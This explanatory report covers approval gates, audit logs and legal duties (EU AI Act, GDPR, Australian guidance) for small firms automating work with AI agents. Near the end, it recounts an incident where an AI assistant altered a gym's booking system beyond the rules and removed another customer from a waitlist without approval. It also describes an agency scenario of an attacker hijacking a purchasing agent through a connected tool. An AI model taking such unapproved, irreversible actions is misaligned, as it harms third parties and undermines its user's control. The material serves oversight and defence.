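# Voluntary Approval Gates and Audit Logs in AI Workflow Automation

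## Approval gates and audit logs in automated workflows

Workflow automation is software that runs a chain of steps across business applications when a trigger fires. The trigger might be an incoming email, a submitted web form or a set time, and the steps might copy an address into a customer database, raise an invoice or post a message to a colleague. In newer workflows, a language model can handle one or more of the steps. The model reads free text and proposes an action, which the software can carry out before anyone reviews it.

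Approval gates and audit logs limit what can go wrong in an automated workflow. An approval gate is a point where the workflow stops until a human reviewer approves or rejects the proposed action. An audit log is a lasting record of who or what took each action, when, on what data and with whose approval. Most small organisations that automate refunds or bookings are not legally required to use either control for that work, so they must judge whether the protection justifies the time and money.

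### One refund from start to finish

In an invented example, a shop with five staff sells lamps online. A customer who bought two lamps at £84 each emails to say that one arrived with a cracked shade and asks for a refund. The email's arrival in the support inbox is the trigger. The workflow software looks up the order and passes it to a language model along with the email. The model returns a draft reply and a proposed tool call, which is a single request to a connected program. In this case, the request is for the payment service to refund £84 on that order.

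The workflow now reaches its gate, where the software stores the request, sends it to the shop's owner and waits. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a documentation page for developers on its cloud platform, gives example code for this mechanism, using an expense claim. The workflow checks the claim, reports that it is waiting, and pauses. The pause can last for months, and the rest of the program doesn't have to keep running during it. The developer sets a time limit, seven days in the example, and can add a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24.

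A workflow also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers an approval request. One of Cloudflare's examples treats an expired wait as a failure and stops the workflow. The page's opening example has no such check. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the other example assumes, the opening example would process the expense without approval.

Suppose the owner does answer, and approves. The payment service returns the money, the software sends the reply, and the log gains an entry along these lines:

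| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Customer's email about order 3107, 3 March, 09:12 |
| Source of the proposal | Language model, with its version and instructions |
| Data | Email, photo of the lamp, order record |
| Proposed action | Refund £84.00 to the original card |
| Decision | Owner approved at 09:41 |
| Result | Refund complete, with the payment service's reference number |

Suppose the model misreads the email and proposes £168, the price of both lamps. The owner can catch this only if the approval request shows the amount next to the customer's words. If the request reads only "Approve refund for order 3107?", the owner can't see the mistake. Cloudflare advises developers to show the reviewer exactly what the action will do, including every value the workflow will pass to the tool.

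### Fixed workflows and agents

A person designed the lamp shop's workflow in advance, and the model carries out one step of it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this structure a chain, in which the output of each step feeds the next. Whatever the model writes, the payment step comes after the approval gate, and each email leads to at most one refund.

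An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out through connected software. An agent might receive the same email, along with an instruction to resolve complaints and access to orders, payments, email and customer records. It searches for the order, reads the result, and keeps making tool calls and reading the results until it judges the complaint settled. It might issue the refund, correct a postal address, offer a discount code and write to the courier. A similar email the next day might lead to different tool calls.

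When a workflow has no fixed sequence of steps, an approval gate has to attach to a tool rather than a step. Cloudflare's platform lets developers mark a tool as needing approval. When model-written code calls that tool, the software records the call and its values, then pauses before the tool runs. After approval, it reruns the code from the start, using stored results for the calls that had already finished, and then makes the approved call.

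A tool-by-tool gate is bad at catching the actions Huang and Zhou warn are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Twelve refunds of £15 to the same customer may each look reasonable to a reviewer who sees them one at a time over a fortnight.

### What each control can do

A gate can prevent harm because the decision comes before the action. This matters most for irreversible actions, which nobody can undo without excessive expense or effort, such as an external payment or a deletion without a backup. Once £168 has gone back to the customer's card, the shop can ask for half of it but may not get it. A gate matters less when the agent enters a wrong postcode, because someone can correct it.

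How much harm an approval gate prevents depends on the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer stops. If ten of 200 proposed refunds are wrong and the shop owner stops eight of those ten, the catch rate is 80%. A false rejection is a legitimate action that the reviewer stops. In this example, each one leaves a customer waiting for money the shop owes. The catch rate is misleading without the number of false rejections, because an owner who rejected every refund would have a catch rate of 100%.

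The reviewer's attention also tends to decline as approval requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue. Huang and Zhou note that people approve by reflex when there are too many prompts, but an irreversible mistake can get through when there are too few. They propose first applying rules that forbid actions, which override everything else, then rules that allow low-risk actions. Whatever remains goes to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The lamp shop might forbid any change to the bank account that receives its takings, allow order look-ups, and send refunds to the owner. Huang and Zhou also note that coarse rules block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. Another option is to have an AI model, called a classifier, decide whether some actions may run without a person's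 approval, as Anthropic has done with its coding agent Claude Code.

A log is useful only after the action has happened, and only if somebody reads it. A bookkeeper who compares the month's refunds with the complaints can spot the £168 refund. The log entry shows what information the model had, so the owner can tell whether the model misread it or the order record was wrong. It also gives the customer's name and the amount to ask for. If a different customer insists that a refund never came, the shop can show the date and payment reference. A log can also help prevent a repeat if the owner reads it in time and corrects the model's instructions.

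Many workflow tools keep an execution history, a record of recent workflow runs that looks like an audit log. It exists for debugging, and the tool often deletes it after a set time. It may include the full input and output of every step but not the name of the person who approved a refund. If the history goes back only 30 days, a shop that receives a complaint in the summer about a payment made in the spring won't find a record of it there.

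Even a purpose-built record can be incomplete and editable. Cloudflare's page includes code for an audit table with six columns: an entry number, the workflow, the decision, who made it, when, and an optional reason. The table omits the amount, the recipient and the outcome, so a reader would have to match each row with other records to find them. The decision column accepts only "approved" or "rejected", with no separate value for a request that expired unanswered. The page describes the record as immutable, but the code creates an ordinary database table and does nothing to stop someone with access from changing a row.

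### Four places for a person

Requiring a person's approval before an action is the strictest form of human review and often the slowest, because the customer has to wait until the owner sees the request. If the owner doesn't respond, the workflow is still safe as long as the developer has made the request expire without issuing a refund.

The person can instead edit a draft. The model prepares the reply and fills in the refund form, and the owner corrects both and presses send. This takes longer per case than clicking a button, but the owner can change £168 to £84 instead of rejecting the request and starting again. Editing suits letters and quotations particularly well, where the draft is often mostly right.

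When a workflow gives notice and time to undo, the owner's silence lets an action proceed instead of blocking it. For example, the workflow notifies the owner that it will issue a refund in two hours unless someone objects. Ordinary cases then require almost no effort from the owner, but an error that arrives on a Sunday morning, when no one is checking, goes through. The owner also needs either enough time to object before the refund is issued or a way to reverse it afterward.

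Checking a sample afterwards takes the least work, and it is better at catching repeated errors than isolated ones. Say the shop issues 40 refunds in a month, two of them wrong, and the owner checks four at random. The chance that those four include at least one of the wrong ones is 1 − (38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37), or about 19%. If a bad instruction has made 20 of the 40 wrong, the same four checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time, though only after the refunds have been paid.

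A shop can combine these. It might check a sample of refunds under £30 and put a gate in front of anything over £100.

### Limits that need no reviewer

Narrow permissions and spending caps can provide some of the protection that people want from an approval gate. If the workflow's access key for the payment service allows only refunds on existing orders, no reviewer has to watch for a transfer to a stranger's account. A cap of £100 per refund would stop the £168 mistake without a reviewer. A second cap of £300 a day would limit total daily refunds, though a wrong refund of £90 would pass both.

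Draft-only access lets the model write to the drafts folder but not send email. A faulty approval gate may still release an email, whereas software without permission to send cannot send one at all. Backups can restore a customer list that an agent has overwritten, as it was at the last backup, but they cannot recall an email or a payment.

Huang and Zhou group several such limits under the name "Blast Radius Control" and arrange them in layers. The innermost layer is a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer in which the agent runs. The next layers outward are restrictions on files and networks, limits on the number of requests, and a budget cap. Huang and Zhou intend these layers to work alongside approval gates, because damage can occur even with gates in place, but they note that limits can also make gates less necessary. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, can offer a mode that runs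 without asking because its sandbox limits the damage. Such limits also restrict what an agent can usefully do. A £50 cap would prevent the lamp shop's workflow from issuing even the correct £84 refund, and the owner would again have to issue it by hand.

### How many small firms let AI act

Official surveys measure overall AI use better than they measure the use of agents. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), less than 20% of American firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI in the months to May 2026. The UK's Office for National Statistics put the share at 28% for firms with up to nine employees in June. Neither figure separates an agent that issues refunds from a chatbot that drafts emails. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) groups agents and chatbots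 in a single category, "virtual agents or chat bots".

*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports on a survey for the OECD, run in late 2025 and early 2026, which found that 3.6% of 1,240 small and medium-sized firms deployed AI agents, while 75% used off-the-shelf AI tools. The firms with agents mainly used them for multi-step work such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. The researchers warn against treating the results as representative, because about three quarters of the answers came from Japan and the survey reached firms through online platforms. Firms that sell through such platforms are probably more digital than most, which suggests that the share of all small firms using agents at the time was even lower.

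An older survey with a better-drawn sample also found that few businesses used agents. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is based on interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 3,500 businesses that had at least five employees. Only 16% used AI, and 7% of those had agents, which is roughly 1% of all the businesses. This figure is uncertain because very few businesses in follow-up interviews could define how agentic AI worked.

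TechInformed reports a much higher figure from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, which found that 34% of small-business leaders were piloting agents for workflow automation. Pilots are far from routine use, and Upwork is a vendor with an interest in the subject, so the OECD figure is the safer guide to what small firms were using.

Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026) illustrates the gap between using AI to chat and using it to carry out tasks. It draws on a May 2026 survey of 1,320 firms, of which half had access to an AI chat tool and 6% had AI built into daily work across the business. One case study describes Zoe Thomas, an author who uses free chatbots to do research and polish her prose. She would also like to automate mailings, but the obstacle is "knowing how to translate that into actually getting it to send them".

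### What counts as voluntary

A voluntary control is a safeguard that no law requires an organisation to use for a particular system. Whether a control is voluntary therefore depends on the system. For example, the EU's AI Act may require logs and human oversight for a company's software that ranks job applicants but not for its refund workflow.

A control can be voluntary even when an outsider asks for it. Before signing a contract, a large customer might ask the firm to have a second person approve payments. An insurer might ask for the same before covering fraud losses, and a certification standard might require logging. The firm can refuse and go without the contract, the insurance or the certificate. If it agrees, the control may become a contractual duty, but the firm chose to accept that duty.

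Businesses also have reasons to use approval gates that don't involve outsiders. Cloudflare lists safety, quality and users' trust, alongside regulatory compliance, as reasons for putting a person in the loop. Human checking of some kind is already common. In DSIT's survey, 84% of the businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs or decisions, and 2% reported none. That question covered everything from glancing over a chatbot's paragraph to authorising a payment, so the 84% is a poor measure of how many had a gate. An owner who normally reads each refund may skip a few when busy, whereas a workflow with a working gate holds the payment until someone approves or rejects it.

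## The EU AI Act: which systems must have logs and human oversight

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. A firm is not exempt just because it is small.

The Act splits the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system for work. A firm that subscribes to a recruitment tool is normally a deployer, but if it builds its own tool, it can become a provider without realising.

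### How a system comes to be high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift. That rule rarely applies to office workflows. The relevant text for them is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The employment entry covers systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications" and systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. Another entry covers credit scoring of individuals, but not fraud detection. The list doesn't include bookkeeping or customer service.

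A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6*, part of an online edition of the Act, lists four conditions, any one of which can be enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider who relies on this exemption must register the system and, before releasing it, document the reasoning.

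The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job fits that definition closely, so its provider would struggle to claim the exemption by arguing that the tool is merely preparatory.

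The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, shows which hiring software is high-risk. Software that scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk. Software that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications or checks a professional licence against an official register is exempt. So is software that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The Commission calls this extraction a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, which suggests that the boundary between the two conditions is not very clear even to the Commission.

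Adding an approval gate doesn't take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers not to assume that it does. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or a refinement of finished work. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels applicants low, medium or high risk. The tool itself is classed as high-risk because its labels heavily influence who advances, even though a caseworker formally reviews the files.

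Splitting the work into steps doesn't do much to avoid the high-risk rules either. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines extend the same approach to AI agents that coordinate through interconnected actions. A component can be exempt only if it is truly separable, does procedural or preparatory work and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. A step that reads CVs into a table is probably exempt by itself, but the exemption looks much weaker if the next step ranks the applicants from that table.

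### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that do remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs from these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

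There is no equivalent list for a recruitment tool. Its log must be adequate for the purposes above, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require it to record the name of the person who approved a rejection. The information a deployer gets will depend a good deal on the product, as it does with Microsoft's audit logs.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control (text in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act). Article 26 has a matching rule for deployers. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other law, especially on data protection, can change it. An execution history that the software deletes after 30 days would not meet the six-month requirement if it were the deployer's only copy.

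The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, context and autonomy.

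The article does not require an approval gate for every system. For example, a person who can override an AI system's rejection of an applicant may learn of it only after the applicant has been emailed. For remote biometric identification, the article does require two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other systems, a gate may be the sensible way to provide effective oversight, particularly where a decision is hard to reverse, but a provider could also argue that monitoring and a stop button are enough.

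Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The provider must supply the system to the deployer in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examine the legal effect of naming the bias in the Act, describe this as a duty to enable awareness. A warning on the approval screen might go some way towards meeting this modest duty, but the reviewer might still approve everything, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

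The deployer's duties are more practical. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- use the system according to its instructions, and monitor how it operates;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk covered by the Act;
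- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers may organise their own staff and resources as they choose to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

A small firm may find it harder to prove that it meets these requirements than to meet them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that evidence of oversight would be a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It does not count an organisational chart as evidence. It also observes that most mid-sized companies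 have a retention policy but often can't show that the policy covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The dates in force in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It kept the duties described above. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date of 2 August 2026, which IAPP's article and many other guides give. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to apply the rules.

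Other parts of the Act already apply. The bans on certain practices and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI have applied since February 2025. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the Omnibus didn't defer it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

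Some recruitment tools will remain outside the rules even after December 2027. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before then is exempt unless its design changes significantly from that date onwards. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design is unchanged. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A small firm could therefore be using an older tool in 2029 with no duty under Article 26 to keep its logs. The amended article doesn't settle whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant design change, which could matter because software suppliers often replace models.

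### Three workflows in one firm

Take an invented furniture maker in Ghent with nine staff. It uses AI to sort supplier invoices, answer customers and screen job applicants.

| Workflow | High-risk? | AI Act duties in December 2026 | Duties added in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting invoices | No | Support staff's AI literacy | None |
| Customer chatbot | No | AI literacy; the provider must ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI | None |
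| Screening applicants | Yes | AI literacy | Competent oversight, monitoring, log retention and notice to applicants, unless the exception for older systems applies |

The invoice workflow might not involve an AI system. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* points out that the Act doesn't cover every software application or automated decision system. A fixed rule that files invoices by the sender's address is probably outside it. If a language model reads the invoices, the firm is using AI, but for a purpose that Annex III doesn't list. That leaves the literacy duty, which the Omnibus softened. The firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. It could reasonably start by showing the bookkeeper how the model tends to confuse credit notes with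 invoices.

The answer could change if the firm began using the same records to score private customers on whether they were likely to pay by instalments. That would look like an assessment of individuals' creditworthiness, which Annex III does list. Scoring a limited company in the same way wouldn't fall under that entry, because it covers only natural persons.

For the chatbot, the main duty is disclosure under Article 50. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the furniture maker buys the chatbot, the supplier must build in the notice. If the furniture maker builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name, it must do this itself. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and the extra time that the Omnibus gave to systems already on the market ran out on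 2 December 2026. None of these rules requires human approval of the chatbot's answers or a log of them. A telephone version that tried to detect anger in callers' voices would be subject to the Act's logging and human oversight requirements, because emotion recognition is in Annex III.

A tool that filters or ranks job applicants is high-risk. If the furniture maker buys such a tool, it is a deployer and will have the duties in Article 26. If it instead uses a workflow tool to connect an application form to a general-purpose model and asks for the five best candidates, it becomes the provider of the resulting system under Article 25, because it has put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. It would then need the technical documentation, risk management and conformity assessment that the Act requires of providers, although small firms can use simplified forms for some of this. The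 original supplier would normally have to help unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the supplier's terms are worth reading before the firm starts.

For nine people, the cheapest lawful choice may be to let the software organise the CVs and have a person read them.

### Voluntary codes for everything else

For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 95 directs the EU's AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct under which firms voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements. Those requirements include the logging capability in Article 12 and the oversight measures in Article 14. They don't include the log retention periods, which are in a different part of the Act (Articles 19 and 26), but a code can still set one. A firm can write its own code, or a trade association can write one for its members.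 The Omnibus requires the authorities to consider the needs of small firms, and now slightly larger ones, when they encourage such codes.

The furniture maker can ignore Article 95 without penalty. But if a trader advertises that it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it, EU consumer law can treat this as misleading. A firm that tells customers "a person checks every refund" may also break that law if some refunds go unchecked. Some governments outside the EU offer only advice in this area, such as Australia's voluntary guidance for small businesses.

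### Liability without a specific duty

Even if the AI Act requires no logging or oversight for a workflow, a firm using it can still break other laws. Data protection law is the most immediate example, since it applies to the furniture maker's applicants now rather than from December 2027.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives recruitment with no human intervention as an example. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. Automatically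 rejecting a job applicant very likely affects the person enough for Article 22 to apply, but a chatbot's refusal of a small refund probably doesn't, and sorting an invoice clearly doesn't.

An approval gate can make a legal difference here, though it couldn't for the high-risk classification, because a decision that a person really makes isn't solely automated. A formal sign-off may not be enough. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The reasoning carries over naturally to an employer who invites the top five candidates on a ranked list and never opens the other files.

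The UK has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new law permits more automated decisions than the old one, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. But organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

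The UK's data-protection regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office, had already explained what meaningful involvement requires in its AI guidance under the earlier law. Reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it alongside the other available information, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. An owner who clears 40 proposed rejections in two minutes would have trouble meeting that standard, however well the gate works. A log could help show whether a reviewer met it, if it recorded how long each application was open and how often the reviewer disagreed with the system.

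A more ordinary risk is that the chatbot gives a customer false information, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, and he kept a screenshot of the reply. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims made after travel.

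Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and the outcome elsewhere would depend on local consumer and contract law. Still, there seems little reason for a court to treat a furniture maker more leniently because the wrong answer came from software the firm chose to install.

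Requiring approval for refunds wouldn't have prevented Air Canada's mistake, because the harm came from the chatbot's wrong answer, and the customer had bought his ticket before anybody considered a refund. Having a person approve every reply would have caught the error only if that person knew the fare rules, and would have removed most of the reason for having a chatbot. A log of conversations is more realistic, and would let a firm find other customers who received the same wrong answer and check a complaint without relying on the customer's screenshot.

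The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and rules differ from state to state. Colorado came closest to the EU's approach with a 2024 law on high-risk AI, but postponed it to June 2026 and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated tools that influence important decisions such as hiring, explaining unfavourable outcomes and offering a route to human review. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when they use AI in hiring decisions, and has prohibited uses that have a discriminatory effect. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers with at least five staff to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

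## Australia's voluntary guidance for small businesses

Australia has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. A small firm that lets an AI agent book jobs and refund deposits must still obey consumer, employment and other general laws, but no AI statute requires it to log the agent's actions or have a person approve the refunds. The federal government offers advice on human control and record-keeping, but firms face no penalty for ignoring it.

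### From ten guardrails to six practices

The advice began as preparation for binding rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) contains ten "guardrails", and the department aligned the first nine with mandatory guardrails that the government was then proposing for high-risk AI. In a statement carried by Scimex (2024), a science news service, the government described the standard as a way to give businesses certainty before the mandatory rules arrived. The government never introduced those rules, and its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relies mainly on existing laws.

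The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* lists eight tasks under Guardrail 5, which covers human control. They include giving a competent person authority over each AI system and writing down, before the system goes live, how that person will oversee it. None of the eight is an approval gate, so a firm could complete them all and still let its agent issue refunds without anyone seeing them, as long as someone had the means to intervene.

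Under Guardrail 9, a firm keeps records so that third parties can assess whether it complies with the standard. The firm's inventory has eleven kinds of information about each AI system, including who is accountable for it, what its training data was and what any audits found. The inventory would show that a firm has a refund agent, but not that the agent sent A$150 to a particular customer on a particular day. Guardrail 4 mentions "auditable monitoring logs", but these document the firm's monitoring of the system rather than each action the system takes.

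A firm with three AI systems would have 33 inventory items to fill in, and only the suppliers would know some of the answers. In UTS (2025), Melanie Marks of the consultancy elevenM said that small firms needed easy-to-use tools and that her project with the university was exploring how to make the standard suit those firms.

In October 2025 the government updated the standard with the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). The centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices, cut redundant language and widened the audience to include developers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the change was a response to businesses that wanted clearer, simpler and more actionable advice. *Foundations*, a ten-page version for organisations new to AI, has 13 steps for getting started and leaves another 17 for later. The longer implementation guidance includes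 an appendix that maps the old standard onto the new practices.

Under the new guidance, human oversight should match the system's autonomy and the stakes. The National AI Centre suggests automated monitoring for low-stakes uses and "mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions". It also suggests points where a person can pause, override, roll back or shut down the system. This is much closer to an approval gate than guardrail 5 was. But *Foundations* sets no threshold for high stakes, so an owner has to decide whether an A$150 refund qualifies.

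The new record-keeping advice is lighter. *Foundations* recommends that a firm keep a register of its AI systems and how it uses them, and document what it does under the six practices so that it can review its governance later. The centre supplies a template for the register. *Foundations* no longer gives satisfying third parties as a reason to keep records. According to the 2024 text, a firm's records might be used in future conformity assessments, but in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had urged a pause on the mandatory rules that would have required those assessments. That probably made it harder to justify keeping a detailed file on every system. *Foundations* still doesn't recommend logging individual actions, although one of its later steps is to investigate and document incidents, which is difficult without such a log.

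### What the cyber agencies recommend for agents

*Foundations* contains little advice specific to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives more. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Letting AI act for you?*, a Dynamic Business article for Australian business owners, notes that parts of the directorate's guidance are highly technical.

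The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value. They want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, although an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never propose them. The two recommendations are compatible if the approval gate is meant to catch actions outside the agent's usual tasks. For example, an agent that normally books appointments might occasionally propose a refund, and the gate would stop it from issuing one without a person's approval.

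A hypothetical plumbing business in Ballarat can illustrate how much of this guidance a firm without IT staff could follow. The business has six employees and buys an AI agent to answer enquiries, book jobs and refund call-out deposits of A$150.

A small business can easily start small. For the first few weeks, the agent can draft replies for the office manager to send. It can then take over bookings, with refunds coming last or not at all. Deciding when to give the agent more responsibility is harder, because the agencies recommend evaluating it continuously but don't say how many good results are enough. If the manager checks 50 drafts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at a 95% confidence limit. That might be good enough for bookings, which the office can correct, but it's weak grounds for letting the agent issue refunds unsupervised.

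**Limiting access** is only partly within the owner's control. The owner can give the agent its own account, connect it to the job calendar but not the payroll, and set a refund cap if the payment service offers one. The agencies give two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that sees everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If the email software offers only full access or none, the business could move enquiries to a separate mailbox. But the agencies also want agents to give fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. A plumber can't build this feature and can only ask the supplier whether the product has it. The National AI Centre similarly tells buyers to ask for proof that a supplier has tested its system.

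**Approval** requires a rule, software that enforces it and a person who is available to answer. The agencies say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An instruction like "check with me before doing anything important" therefore isn't enough, because the agent would decide what was important. A fixed list is better, and Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* suggests payments, deletions and messages to customers. The owner can write that list quickly, but replies to customers will be delayed whenever the owner is too busy to approve them.

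**Logging** is the hardest of the four. The agencies recommend recording an agent's prompts, tool calls, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also recommend denying the agent write access to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. They acknowledge that these logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, making useful information hard to extract.

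A complete audit log can still be misleading. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes control of a purchasing agent through a minor tool connected to it, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted agent. The plumbing business can't run the several independent monitoring systems the agencies recommend, but it has a bank statement that its agent can't edit. Once a month, the office manager could compare refunds on the statement with cancelled jobs, and copy the agent's log to a folder the agent can't access. The comparison would reveal a refund with no matching cancellation, but not necessarily the reason for it.

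A small firm can also be harmed by an agent that it doesn't control. Dynamic Business describes an incident from August 2026 in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse what it had done. The assistant's user hadn't approved this method, and an approval gate in the user's software might have stopped it. A gate on the gym's own AI workflows wouldn't have helped, because the agent wasn't part of them. The gym's best protection would have been a booking system that refused early reservations and changes to other customers' places, whether a person or an agent requested them.

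### What small firms say they do

The main evidence on small firms comes from the SME AI Pulse, a monthly survey that the research company Fifth Quadrant runs for the National AI Centre. Each round covers at least 400 owners and decision-makers at small and medium-sized firms, with answers weighted by industry, location and size to resemble the national mix. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of firms had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. The previous quarter's figure was 45%, but with about 1,200 responses per quarter, a two-point change could easily be chance.

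The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* found a far lower rate, with around 11% of small and micro businesses using AI. The bureau surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses of all sizes about the financial year that ended in June 2025, an earlier period than the Pulse covers. The Pulse also draws its respondents from research panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other owners. A survey by the bank NAB (2026) supports the higher figure, finding that 40% of small and medium-sized firms were actively using AI. Differences in timing, samples and definitions could explain much of the gap, but the gap is too wide to treat 43% as a settled measure of adoption.

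About half of the current AI users in the Pulse said they checked AI outputs before the outputs affected customers. Saadeldin reports that this was the most common safeguard, and that far fewer firms told customers they used AI or had a formal complaints process. If half of users check outputs, then roughly one firm in five does so using the Pulse's adoption figure, or one in 18 small firms using the bureau's.

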